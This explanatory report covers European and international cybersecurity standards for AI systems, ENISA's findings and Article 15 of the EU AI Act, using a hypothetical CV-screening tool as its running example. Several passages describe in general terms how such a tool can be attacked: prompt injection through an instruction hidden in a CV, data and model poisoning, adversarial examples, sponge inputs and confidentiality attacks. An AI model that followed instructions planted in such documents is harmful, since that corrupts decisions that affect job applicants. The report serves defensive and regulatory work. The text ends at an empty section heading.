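# Cybersecurity standards for AI systems: risk classification, risk management, protection of learning algorithms, and certification

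## What does it mean to secure an AI system, and what can a standard do?

An AI system is software, or a machine, that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. People can attack it as they would any software, through stolen passwords, unpatched servers and bugs. Because the system learned its behaviour from data, they can also change what it does by tampering with that data or carefully crafting an input, without breaking into a computer. Securing an AI system means keeping it working as intended and protecting its confidential information despite these attacks.

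Standards bodies have been trying since at least 2019 to write down what securing an AI system takes. Much of the vocabulary now comes from two European texts. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), numbered prEN 18282, is a draft standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, is a finished standard that covers AI systems more generally.

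### How a model learns, and what there is to protect

The central component of an AI system is its model, a trained mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. The function contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training means running examples through the model and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. Nobody writes out the rules that the finished model follows; they are implicit in the parameters. After training, the system feeds the model new inputs and passes on its outputs, a step called inference. A developer can also fine-tune a model that somebody else has trained, which means training it a little further on a smaller, more specific set of examples.

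An AI system includes the model, the code that prepares the data, the interfaces through which people and other programs reach the model, and what CEN-CENELEC calls the model's configuration, the settings and instructions that influence how it behaves. With a language model, many of those instructions are ordinary sentences. A prompt is the input that directs the model's response, and a system prompt is a standing set of instructions that guides the model every time anyone uses it.

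In a hypothetical example, a vendor sells a tool for screening job applications, built by fine-tuning a third party's language model on 40,000 past applications. The tool reads the CVs that applicants upload, ranks the applicants, learns from recruiters' feedback on the rankings, and can write to the employer's applicant database. Under EU law, the vendor is the provider because it develops the tool and sells it under its own name, and each employer that uses the tool is a deployer.

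This product is ordinary, but nearly every feature gives an attacker something to exploit, and ETSI has requirements for most of them. The language model is an external component, so the vendor has to assess its AI-specific risks before building on it. Because the tool can write to a database, the vendor and the employer have to limit its permissions there to what it needs to function. The tool learns from feedback, so new data keeps reaching the model, and ETSI wants the developer to repeat the data checks whenever it revises the model in response. The CVs also come from strangers who have a strong interest in the result.

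ETSI arranges its requirements in five phases, from design to end of life, and maps them onto the life-cycle stages in ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terms. An asset is anything of value that needs protection, and ETSI counts data, models, prompts, processing pipelines and programming interfaces (APIs) among them. For the CV tool, the phases and the main assets at stake look roughly like this:

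| ETSI phase | ISO/IEC 22989 stage | What happens to the CV tool | Main assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Design and development | The vendor decides what the tool may do and picks a language model | The third party's model, the design documents |
| Secure development | Design and development | The vendor fine-tunes and tests the model | The 40,000 applications, test data, model parameters, system prompt, training pipeline |
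| Secure deployment | Deployment | The employer connects the tool to its own systems | APIs, access permissions, configuration |
| Secure maintenance | Operations and monitoring | The tool ranks applicants and learns from feedback | Uploaded CVs, recruiters' feedback, applicant database, logs, model updates |
| Secure end of life | Retirement | The vendor or employer withdraws the tool | Leftover copies of the data and the model |

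ETSI also requires organisations to keep an inventory of these assets and the connections between them. The connections matter more than they would in an inventory of laptops, because an attacker can sometimes infer parts of a model's training data from its outputs. The 40,000 applications contain personal information, so a vendor that deletes them but keeps old copies of the fine-tuned model may not have removed that information.

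### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers have long classified what can go wrong under three properties. Confidentiality means that information reaches only people authorised to see it. Integrity means accuracy and completeness. Availability means that authorised users can access and use something when they need it. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, matches each property with attacks specific to AI.

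An attacker can breach confidentiality by sending a model carefully chosen inputs and studying the outputs, either to copy the model or to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. Against the CV tool, the second attack could reveal that a named person once applied for a job. An attack on integrity might make small changes to an input that cause a large change in the output, so that an applicant with a doctored CV jumps up the ranking. An attack on availability can use a "sponge", an input built to make the model compute for as long as possible. A few sponges on the closing day for applications could leave recruiters with no ranking.

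Integrity is harder to judge in a model than in a payroll file, where a figure that differs from the one the accountant entered shows that something has gone wrong, because a model makes mistakes even when nobody has tampered with it. Two common measures of a model's performance are precision and recall. For the CV tool, precision is the share of applicants marked as suitable who really are suitable, and recall is the share of suitable applicants whom the tool marks as such. Bezombes and colleagues point out that a machine-learning system cannot reach 100% on both, and that developers trade one off against the other. A bad ranking is therefore weak evidence of an attack. Bezombes and colleagues also suggest that users who know the normal values of these measures could treat readings outside them as a possible sign of an incident. They add that this check works better against large-scale attacks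 than against specific ones, since a single applicant who manipulates the CV tool, for example, would hardly change the averages.

The remaining terms describe how harm occurs. A threat is something that could damage an asset, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets it do so, and a measure is any action taken in response. Risk is the resulting potential for loss, which CEN-CENELEC expresses as the size of the loss combined with the probability of the incident.

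Suppose the asset is the CV tool's ranking, and the threat is an applicant who hides an instruction to the model in the text of a CV, a form of prompt injection. The vulnerability is that a language model receives both the vendor's instructions and the applicant's text as words, and does not reliably keep them apart. CEN-CENELEC groups measures against an attack by whether they prevent it, detect it, respond to it, resolve it or control its consequences. The vendor might scan uploads for hidden text, which is detection. It might also require a recruiter to approve every change to the database. The model could still follow the hidden instruction, but the instruction would do less damage, so the risk would be lower even though the vulnerability remained.

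CEN-CENELEC's draft defines risk in two ways. "Cybersecurity risk" concerns loss or disruption from an incident, and an explanatory note ties it to harm to an organisation. "Risk" alone, a definition taken from the EU's AI Act, combines the probability of harm with its severity, whoever suffers it. The two can differ greatly for the CV tool. If a manipulated ranking puts a capable applicant at the bottom, the applicant loses a chance at a job, while the employer hires someone else and may never notice that it has lost anything.

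### Attacks, accidents and other uses of AI

Bezombes and colleagues describe a narrow and a broad sense of AI cybersecurity. In the narrow sense, it means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of assets against attack throughout the life cycle. The broad sense adds features that make a system trustworthy, including data quality, human oversight, robustness, accuracy, explainability and traceability.

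The CV tool might rank women below equally qualified men because the 40,000 past applications record years of skewed hiring, which is a data quality problem, or because somebody deliberately gave it skewed feedback. Only the deliberate case is a security problem in the narrow sense, but applicants fare the same in both, and the same review of the data might well uncover either. Bezombes and colleagues use the narrow sense for their analysis but keep the broad one in view, largely for this reason. They note that oversight helps people monitor a system in general and also spot abnormal behaviour caused by an attack.

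A standard can be specific about the narrow sense, but the narrow sense leaves things out. The newest international document in the field is ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), published on 14 October 2026. IsecT (2026), in *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary on its website about security standards, observes that the document deals mainly with deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and largely disregards design flaws, bugs, power problems, and insiders in the organisations that develop and use AI. That complaint is fair for the CV tool, since the employer's own recruiters have the easiest access to its feedback channel.

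CEN-CENELEC's draft sets a different boundary, covering only what is specific to AI and leaving the ordinary security of servers, networks and software to other standards. This division is sensible, but a vendor could follow the draft fully and still have the applicant database stolen by an attacker who guesses a password.

Both senses differ from using AI as a tool for security or crime, as when a company uses an AI system to spot intruders on its network or a fraudster has a language model write convincing emails. Neither use shows whether the AI system itself is secure. The categories overlap, though, because an intrusion detector is also an AI system that attackers can try to fool. Bezombes and colleagues thought it most likely that some algorithms would attack AI systems while others protected them.

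### What a technical standard is

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out an agreed way of doing something, so that different organisations can do it the same way and outsiders can check that they have. Following a standard is normally voluntary, but a contract or a law can give it legal force. EU law does this in a particular way that needs separate explanation.

These documents give certain verbs fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, and an organisation that does not meet it cannot claim to meet the standard. "Should" marks a recommendation. "May" gives permission and "can" states a possibility, which is why CEN-CENELEC changed the law's "may" to "can" when it copied the AI Act's definition of an AI system. ETSI bans "must" except in direct citations.

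ETSI's provisions on testing show the difference. Developers *shall* ensure that the models and systems they release have been tested as part of a security assessment, and they *should* use independent testers with the relevant skills. The vendor of the CV tool could therefore test its product entirely in-house and still conform. Even a "shall" can leave room for judgment. Developers *shall* protect training data and model weights that might be confidential with "proportionate protections", but somebody has to decide what is proportionate.

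Some standards, such as ISO/IEC 27090, offer guidance but contain no requirements. According to IsecT, ISO/IEC 27090 has about a page on each threat, covering what it is, what an attack might lead to, and how to detect and mitigate it. An organisation can learn a good deal from such a document but cannot pass or fail it.

Standards also differ in what they apply to. Management-system standards cover how an organisation runs its affairs. ISO/IEC 27001 is the best known for security, and ISO 9001 is a similar standard for quality. Other standards apply to products, such as ISO/IEC 15408, which sets criteria for evaluating the security of IT products. Bezombes and colleagues stress that it is the organisation that complies with ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO 9001, and that choosing the right security measures for a given system requires analysing that system. The CV vendor might train its staff, control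 its office network and review its risks every quarter, all as ISO/IEC 27001 requires, without ever checking whether a hidden sentence in a CV can change a ranking. ETSI's standard covers both organisation and system, with provisions on staff training and on the AI system's permissions.

Even a standard written for exactly this product could not make it completely safe. CEN-CENELEC's draft states that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk, and it allows a provider to substitute other measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies the choice in its technical documentation. ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after organisations apply controls. A standard can still give the vendor, the employer and an outside assessor the same terms and the same list of things to do. Where the requirements are precise enough, all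 three can also use it to determine whether the vendor has done those things.

### Who writes them

ISO and IEC are worldwide standards organisations that handle information technology through a joint committee. Its subcommittee 27 deals with security and produced ISO/IEC 27090, while subcommittee 42 deals with AI.

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. They can adopt those bodies' standards as European ones under standing agreements, and they also write their own. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, which must adopt a finished European standard unchanged. In 2023 Bezombes and colleagues found the work split between a cybersecurity committee, which took the narrow view, and an AI committee, which took the broad one. The draft on AI cybersecurity came from the AI committee, through a working group that CEN and CENELEC describe as joint.

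ETSI began in telecommunications and set up a group on the security of AI in 2019. It is also a European standards organisation, so its texts become national standards in the same way. For example, Estonia's version of ETSI's AI security standard took effect on 31 December 2025. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, released a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023.

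Many other bodies also write standards for AI. Bezombes and colleagues cite a survey that found more than 250 documents and most likely missed many others, and they saw very little consistency among the bodies. They also found it almost impossible to read documents still in development. Price can be an obstacle even once a document is available. ETSI's standard is free to download, but the German standards institute DIN listed the final draft of the ISO/IEC guidance at €233.60 and up.

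## What did ENISA find missing from existing standards?

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises governments and prepares certification schemes. It doesn't write technical standards, but it has spent several years examining whether existing ones are good enough for AI. In its fullest assessment, from March 2023, it found that standards for ordinary software security already deal with a good part of the problem. But it also found that there was still no guidance on applying those standards to AI, no working way to trace data and model components, no metrics and tests suited to machine learning, and no adequate standard on what assessors of AI systems need to know.

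### From threats to defences

ENISA began by identifying threats to AI systems. *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) lists 74 of them, ranging from sabotage to outages, natural disasters and legal action. To compile the list, ENISA divided the AI life cycle into 12 stages, from setting a business goal to judging the finished model's value to the business. It sorted the assets at those stages into six categories, including data, models and people, and worked out how each asset could fail. It drew on published research and a working group of 15 experts from organisations such as Airbus, Mastercard and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, with six observers including ETSI and Europol.

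The list does not rank the threats. ENISA left the assessment of their likelihood and impact to later studies of particular sectors. It also proposed no specific countermeasures, though it called for a "toolbox" of them. The vendor of the CV-screening tool could have used the list to check for threats it had overlooked, but not to decide what to fix first. Standards bodies could offer little help at the time because, according to ENISA, they had not yet studied AI security widely.

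ENISA published countermeasures a year later, in *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021). The agency reviewed more than 200 documents, about a hundred of them on security, classified 40 common algorithms and interviewed its working group. It identified six main threats, including evasion, poisoning and the leaking of models or data, and matched them to 37 security controls, or measures an organisation can put in place. It drew on ISO/IEC 27001, its companion ISO/IEC 27002 and a NIST catalogue for the conventional controls, but had to rely on research papers for the others.

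ENISA classed 21 of the 37 controls as ordinary organisational or technical practice, such as giving each user only the access they need. The other 16 are specific to machine learning, such as adding adversarial examples to the training data. ENISA concluded that the ordinary controls work very well for information systems but need to be combined with the specific ones. Nobody had validated the specific controls in depth or standardised how to apply them, and researchers evaluated them in different ways, so a developer could not easily tell which worked best. Some also had drawbacks. For example, making a model's decisions easier to understand may make the model easier to fool. ENISA asked for standard benchmarks to compare these defences.

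### The argument that AI is software

*Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a March 2023 ENISA report by Bezombes and colleagues, examined whether existing standards could support the AI Act that the European Commission had proposed in 2021. The report was based on a draft of the Act, as the EU did not adopt the final version until 2024.

Bezombes and colleagues surveyed published, unfinished and planned standards, concentrating on ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and ETSI because the EU could use those bodies' documents to support the law. They compared the standards with known attacks on AI and with the draft's requirements. The Commission commented on their work, and outside experts reviewed it.

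Their central argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is in essence software.
2. General standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001, help to secure software.
3. Those standards therefore apply to AI as well, if somebody provides guidance on how to use them.

For example, quality assurance standards for software already cover data manipulation but don't use the term "poisoning". Bezombes and colleagues suggest guidance explaining that data poisoning is a form of data manipulation, so existing measures against manipulation work against it to some extent. The CV vendor might already record who changes a customer's billing data and check unusual entries. With this guidance, it would do the same for the recruiters' feedback used to retrain its model.

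Companies and auditors already know the existing standards, and extending them would be quicker than writing new ones. It would also discourage vendors from buying specialised defences against adversarial examples while leaving their training data on an unsecured server.

### How much of the argument survives

Bezombes and colleagues acknowledge several limits, some more serious than others. One of the less serious is that an AI system includes hardware, infrastructure and people as well as software, but further guidance could cover those other parts.

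Opacity is a more serious problem, and Bezombes and colleagues warn that it might hinder ordinary quality assurance. An engineer can read the code that connects the CV tool to the applicant database and work out what it will do, but nobody can do that with the model's parameters, so the engineer has to rely much more on testing.

The standards of 2023 also had gaps in testing. They did not fully reflect that a machine-learning model accepts far too many inputs to test exhaustively and is sensitive to small changes in them. Several projects on metrics and test procedures were under way, but Bezombes and colleagues found their coverage incomplete.

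The second premise also establishes less than it seems to. As the CV vendor's case showed, an organisation can comply with ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001 without anyone examining a particular AI system. Bezombes and colleagues point to other documents for examining individual systems, including an ETSI method for analysing threats, vulnerabilities and risks (TS 102 165-1). These documents help an analyst find a system's weaknesses, but they cannot provide a defence that researchers have yet to develop.

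The main problem with the condition about guidance is that guidance depends on techniques that work, and in 2023 researchers were still studying how to resist adversarial examples, measure a model's robustness and deal with the forms of poisoning specific to machine learning. Their results were often not comparable, so it was not always clear what worked under which conditions. ISO/IEC had published a first overview of the robustness of neural networks, but Bezombes and colleagues expected it to need regular revision. The draft AI Act named both data poisoning and adversarial examples, so it was likely to impose requirements that standards writers could not yet fully specify.

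The report is not quite consistent on traceability, the ability to establish where data and components came from and what has happened to them. Bezombes and colleagues write in their analysis that standards do not fully address it, but in their conclusions they write that several standards and drafts cover it well, including what became ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, and that it remains largely unaddressed in practice. If the conclusions are right, another standard would help little until organisations follow the existing ones. The CV vendor would need to know who labelled its 40,000 applications and what data went into its third-party language model. It may have no way of finding out what data the model was trained on.

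Continuous learning, in which a system keeps retraining on data from its own use, makes the argument even harder to defend. Bezombes and colleagues considered such a system easy to poison because checking data quality in real time is very hard. A high-risk system that learned continuously would need continuous data checks, monitoring and risk assessment, and perhaps continuous certification. They thought all this feasible in principle but still in need of research. They also noted that nobody had settled how often a system must retrain before its learning counts as continuous, so it is unclear whether the CV tool, which learns from recruiters' feedback, is a continuous learner.

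The argument for relying on existing standards holds almost entirely for ordinary security. A stolen password exposes training data just as it exposes any other file, and more than half of the controls on ENISA's 2021 list are ordinary security controls. The argument holds only in part for data poisoning, because existing practice can govern who supplies and changes the data but may miss a harmful example from a trusted source.

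The argument for applying software standards to AI is weakest for crafted inputs. An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV uses the upload page as intended and breaks no access rule. Programmers protect ordinary software from many hostile inputs by keeping data strictly apart from commands, but that remedy does not work for a language model. The report's claim that "what is applicable to software can be applied to AI" is therefore too strong, even with its condition about guidance. Its more cautious finding, that general standards can partially mitigate the risks, is well supported.

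### Assessors and overlapping standards

Under the draft Act, outside assessors would examine some high-risk systems before sale. Bezombes and colleagues found no standard that adequately covered cybersecurity and described the competence needed to audit, test or certify an AI system. An ISO/IEC project on auditors of AI management systems was in preparation, but they could not tell whether it would be enough. They feared that unqualified assessors would make bad assessments and might even bias the market. For example, a vendor has good reason to choose an assessor who only reads its security policy over one who tests the CV tool for hidden instructions.

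Bezombes and colleagues also worried that the split between AI committees and cybersecurity committees would produce overlapping rules on matters like robustness. A known adversarial attack, for example, should affect both how a developer tests a system and how people oversee it in use. They thought it "inefficient and even counterproductive" to have two sets of standards for the same characteristic.

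Some characteristics also conflict. A full explanation of why the CV tool rejected an applicant improves transparency, but it might help the next applicant manipulate the ranking. If separate standards governed explanations and security, the vendor could satisfy both and still have no agreed way to balance transparency against security. An assessor would have the same problem, since existing standards on trustworthiness often lacked assessment methods.

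### The eight recommendations

Bezombes and colleagues ended with eight recommendations. The first is for everyone, the next three are for standards bodies, and the last four are about preparing for the AI Act. The recommendations have no deadlines or measures of success, so the right-hand column lists a suggested check for each.

| | Recommendation | What would show that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
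| 1 | Use one vocabulary for AI security, including trustworthiness and types of attack | The main standards define the same terms and attacks in the same way |
| 2 | Write guidance on applying software security standards to AI, and follow areas where the technology is not ready | Published guidance links AI threats to existing software controls |
| 3 | Reflect the features of machine learning in standards | Standards contain usable metrics, test procedures and rules for tracing data and components |
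| 4 | Connect cybersecurity committees with AI committees | The committees draft together, and standards on trustworthiness and data quality deal with attacks |
| 5 | Derive security requirements from analysis of the specific system and, where needed, from sector standards | Sector standards build on a general one without contradicting it |
| 6 | Fund research where immature technology holds standards back, and promote benchmarking | Researchers compare defences on shared benchmarks |
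| 7 | Support standards for assessors' tools and competence | A standard sets out what an assessor of AI security must know and be able to do |
| 8 | Keep the AI Act consistent with other cybersecurity laws | The laws state how evidence gathered under one counts under another |

The other laws in recommendation 8 are the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which set up EU security certification, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2022 for products with digital elements. The draft AI Act would have let a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act count towards its security requirements. But as of March 2023, nobody had officially requested a certification scheme for AI, and it was unclear whether the Cybersecurity Act's three assurance levels (basic, substantial and high) would fit the AI Act.

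Several of the eight have seen visible progress. ETSI and CEN-CENELEC both draw on ISO/IEC terminology, which helps with the first. On the second, ISO/IEC 27090 now offers guidance on threats to AI, and ETSI has a security standard for AI systems that combines established practices with measures designed for AI, according to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*. The joint working group behind CEN-CENELEC's draft is the kind of link the fourth called for. On the eighth, a January 2026 proposal to revise the Cybersecurity Act, published by the Council of the European Union, would fully reform ENISA's mandate and help align procedures across legal frameworks.

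### What ENISA has said since

ENISA's *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* appeared on 7 June 2023, less than three months after the report on standards. The Commission had asked the agency to identify existing security practices for AI, the requirements the EU and national authorities already imposed, and how they enforced them. ENISA acknowledged that earlier studies did not fully cover the life cycle, the supporting infrastructure or the supply chain. A summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *ENISA releases comprehensive framework for ensuring cybersecurity in the lifecycle*, lists regulators, developers, manufacturers, service providers and professional users among the framework's intended readers.

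The framework has three layers, with ordinary cybersecurity at the bottom, practices specific to AI above it, and practices for particular sectors on top. ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment* reports that the AI layer includes assessing social as well as technical threats and managing risk continuously. The framework describes the problem better than the claim that AI is software, because it keeps software security as the foundation without implying that the rest only needs explaining. However, it is a guide to good practice and does not provide the missing tests or standards for assessors.

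Some of the gaps remained in January 2025, when Corina Pascu, a cybersecurity expert at ENISA, presented the agency's work on certification strategies for AI. The slides, *AI and Cybersecurity* (Pascu, 2025), still listed retraining and continuous learning as a challenge.

*On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI* (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, June 2025) is an opinion from ENISA's Advisory Group, a panel of outside experts, and does not represent ENISA's official position. It says that AI systems have the same security issues as other IT systems, but that attacks on the algorithms and the poor visibility of data inside a model need extra attention. It also links opacity to recovery from an attack, since an organisation that cannot explain its system's decisions may struggle to investigate a compromise.

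Many of its requests concern gaps already identified in 2021 and 2023. Beltrán Pardo and colleagues want minimum security baselines for different types of AI system, organisation and use, with quantifiable metrics and benchmarks. Their model is Euro NCAP, the body that rates cars for safety. They suggest that the EU could require such an assessment, or a minimum result, before a product goes on sale. They also want standard terminology, a simple risk worksheet for small firms, and a grid comparing the security requirements of different EU laws. They still had to ask for common terms and metrics, which suggests that recommendations 1 and 3 were far from complete.

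Beltrán Pardo and colleagues also ask ENISA to give notified bodies guidance, checklists and templates. A notified body is an outside assessor designated by a member state, but the paper describes these bodies as national institutions that receive notifications about AI systems. The guidance is probably worth having if specialists can confuse the two roles.

By July 2026, ENISA had turned its attention to attackers who use AI. In *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era*, ENISA (2026) warns that the time between discovering a software flaw and exploiting it may have shrunk to hours or minutes. An unnamed organisation told ENISA it had recorded about 80 officially numbered vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026. The figure then rose to about 500 a day with advanced AI tools. ENISA responds that security fundamentals "matter more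 than ever". This strengthens the case for applying general standards to AI systems, since their ordinary code has flaws like any other.

It does less for the defences specific to AI. ENISA proposes EU-wide benchmarks for evaluating advanced models, including simulated chains of attacks, but mainly to measure what the models can do. How well a model breaks into other systems is a poor guide to how well it resists poisoning or a crafted input, so these benchmarks would not fill the gap that ENISA identified in 2021. The agency also recommends that national authorities develop the capacity to evaluate products with AI functions. This implies that ENISA did not think Europe had enough of that capacity, more than three years after Bezombes and colleagues raised the question of assessors' competence.

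## What does EU law require, and how does a standard count as proof?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets a cybersecurity duty for high-risk AI systems. These include software for screening job applicants, so the duty will apply to the CV tool from December 2027. The article names attacks but does not prescribe defences. A provider can choose its own defences and argue that they are good enough, or it can follow a harmonised standard, in which case the law presumes that it complies. The EU has a harmonised standard for quality management, but the one for cybersecurity is still a draft.

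### Article 15

The article covers accuracy and robustness as well as cybersecurity. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to reach and maintain an appropriate level of all three throughout their life cycle. Under paragraph 2, the European Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and paragraph 3 requires providers to state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Under paragraph 4, systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers of systems that keep learning after sale must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape the data the system learns from next. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) splits the article into eight requirements, six of which address AI-specific sources of risk and two of which concern process and documentation.

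Paragraph 5 covers security and requires the system to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

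Most of these terms are easy to illustrate with the CV tool. Someone could submit false recruiter feedback (data poisoning) or tamper with the third-party language model before the vendor fine-tunes it (model poisoning). An applicant could upload a doctored CV (an adversarial example), and a competitor could query the tool to work out whose applications it had learned from (a confidentiality attack). "Model flaws" is harder to illustrate because it isn't a type of attack, the Act doesn't define it, and every model has flaws.

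The list doesn't mention prompt injection, but the general duty covers any attempt to alter the system's outputs by exploiting a vulnerability. The vendor would therefore gain little by arguing that a hidden instruction in a CV isn't an adversarial example. The instruction fits that description only loosely, because a model that follows it hasn't clearly made a mistake.

It is harder to tell whether Article 15 covers theft of the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the article concerns how a system behaves under interference, not the theft or copying of the underlying model. This is a fair reading of the general duty, because copying a model doesn't alter it. But the article's list includes confidentiality attacks, some of which copy a model through queries, so the distinction is less clear than the paper suggests. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its start,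 are also broader. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes one about attacks that compromise a system's "security properties", which would normally include confidentiality. Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties themselves.

### What counts as appropriate

Paragraphs 1 and 5 use the word "appropriate" three times without giving a threshold. According to the recitals, the right level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. This helps where good defences exist, but suppose the best available defence against hidden instructions still lets one doctored CV in fifty change a ranking. The recitals favour the view that a vendor using this defence complies, because nobody could do better. However, the unqualified wording of the general duty favours the view that a system strangers can manipulate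 so easily is not resilient, and that the vendor should limit what the system does or keep it off the market.

The Act doesn't guarantee a measurable threshold for security, although one would help. Paragraph 2 mentions accuracy, robustness and "other relevant performance metrics", but doesn't name cybersecurity.

The boundary between robustness and cybersecurity is also unclear. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds that the definition of robustness and the related provisions are not specific enough, and doubts how much detail the standards will add. The boundary matters because the two duties differ. If an unusual CV layout confuses the tool by accident, the vendor must have made the tool "as resilient as possible", but if an applicant chose that layout to confuse it, the vendor's measures need only be appropriate to the risks. The same CV could fall under either duty, and the vendor may never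 learn whether the applicant meant to confuse the tool.

It is also unclear who counts as an unauthorised third party. An applicant who manipulates the ranking probably does, because the employer has authorised applicants to upload CVs but presumably not to alter the ranking. A recruiter who skews the feedback is harder to classify. Recruiters work for the deployer and have permission to give feedback, so a vendor could argue that paragraph 5 doesn't cover their sabotage. The vendor would still have to address the resulting bias under paragraph 4.

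### How a standard acquires legal force

Some of this vagueness is deliberate. Since 1985, the EU has confined much of its product legislation to essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission set out the procedure in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For AI it works as follows:

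1. The Commission sends the standards organisations a formal request listing the legal requirements it wants them to cover. It sent CEN and CENELEC a request on AI in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025.
2. Experts appointed by national standards bodies write a draft in Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Commission officials attend and advise on the law, but they neither vote nor draft.
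3. CEN and CENELEC put the draft to public enquiry. Anyone can comment, through the national bodies.
4. The national members hold a formal vote on the revised text, and CEN and CENELEC ratify it.
5. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request.
6. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and only then does the standard have legal effect. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, after which the Commission may keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

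The Commission checks whether a standard is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, whether its tests are reproducible, and whether its requirements concern the design and properties of the product rather than the competence or resources of the company that makes it. These criteria are hard to meet in AI security, since ENISA found test results that could not be compared and CEN-CENELEC's draft permits substitute measures.

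The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on AI management systems, could serve as proof of the quality management that Article 17 of the Act requires. It rejected the standard, concluding that its concept of risk and the aims of its management system differ from the Act's. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a company no presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC wrote a new quality management standard, EN 18286, for this purpose.

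### What the presumption is worth

A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements and does not have to prove this from scratch. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, a limit the European Commission repeats in its request. National authorities can also act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

The limit on coverage could matter a great deal for cybersecurity. According to StandICT.eu's *Cybersecurity for AI Systems*, the Commission requested measures against attacks on training data and models, as well as on a system's other digital assets and its computing infrastructure. The CEN-CENELEC draft leaves ordinary security to other standards, so following it might count as proof that the vendor has addressed the attacks listed in paragraph 5, but not attacks on the servers and software around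 the model.

The presumption also affects who assesses the product. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The CV vendor would check its own documentation and quality management and declare that the tool complies. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may assess themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards or common specifications. If these don't exist or aren't fully applied, the provider needs a notified body. Without a harmonised standard, the CV vendor could still assess itself, but with less certainty that its tool complies.

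AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, generally follows the procedure in the law on that product. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose recitals allow notified bodies approved under those product laws to assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk duties begin for such products. Bodies that want to continue will need designation under the AI Act itself. The amendment also introduces codes that specify which products and AI technologies each body may assess, which partly addresses ENISA's worry about unqualified assessors.

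### Other routes to proof

Article 41 allows the European Commission to write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards organisations deliver late or their standards are inadequate. Following these specifications also gives a provider a presumption of conformity, and a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least as good. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any, but said it might issue guidance to cover the delay and would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. The vendor could learn the Commission's views from guidance, but following it would not give the vendor a presumption of conformity.

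Under Article 42, a high-risk system with a certificate from an EU scheme based on the Cybersecurity Act is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but only as far as the certificate covers them. For that presumption to cover attacks on its model, the vendor would first need a scheme that examines them.

Providers can also show compliance through the Cyber Resilience Act. Under its Article 12, a high-risk AI system that meets that law's essential requirements also meets the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the provider's EU declaration of conformity covers them. A provider can therefore prepare one set of security evidence for both laws. The July 2026 amendment copies this rule into the AI Act to make it easier to find.

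This route doesn't let a vendor ignore attacks on the model. The AI Act's recitals say that the risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. The duties on accuracy and robustness also still apply. The route may not be open to the CV vendor at all, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers products and may not cover a tool sold purely as an online service.

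Finally, a provider can rely on its own evidence. The Act doesn't make harmonised standards compulsory, so the provider could document its threats, defences and test results and justify them if an authority asked. This takes more work and leaves more doubt about compliance, particularly for a small company, but it is the only route that doesn't depend on someone else finishing a document.

### The language model underneath

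The Act places separate duties on the company that trained the CV tool's language model. If it is a general-purpose model with systemic risk, a class for the most capable models, Article 55 requires its provider to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This requirement is the Act's most direct protection against theft. *Regulating AI Agents* describes a shift in focus from protecting the model itself to making the product built on it resist manipulation.

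The evidence of compliance also differs. Model providers can follow a code of practice that includes a commitment on security, but such codes give no presumption of conformity, according to the recitals of the July 2026 amendment. The model provider's compliance would also prove nothing about the CV tool, because a model whose parameters are perfectly guarded could still follow instructions hidden in a CV.

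### Late standards and later deadlines

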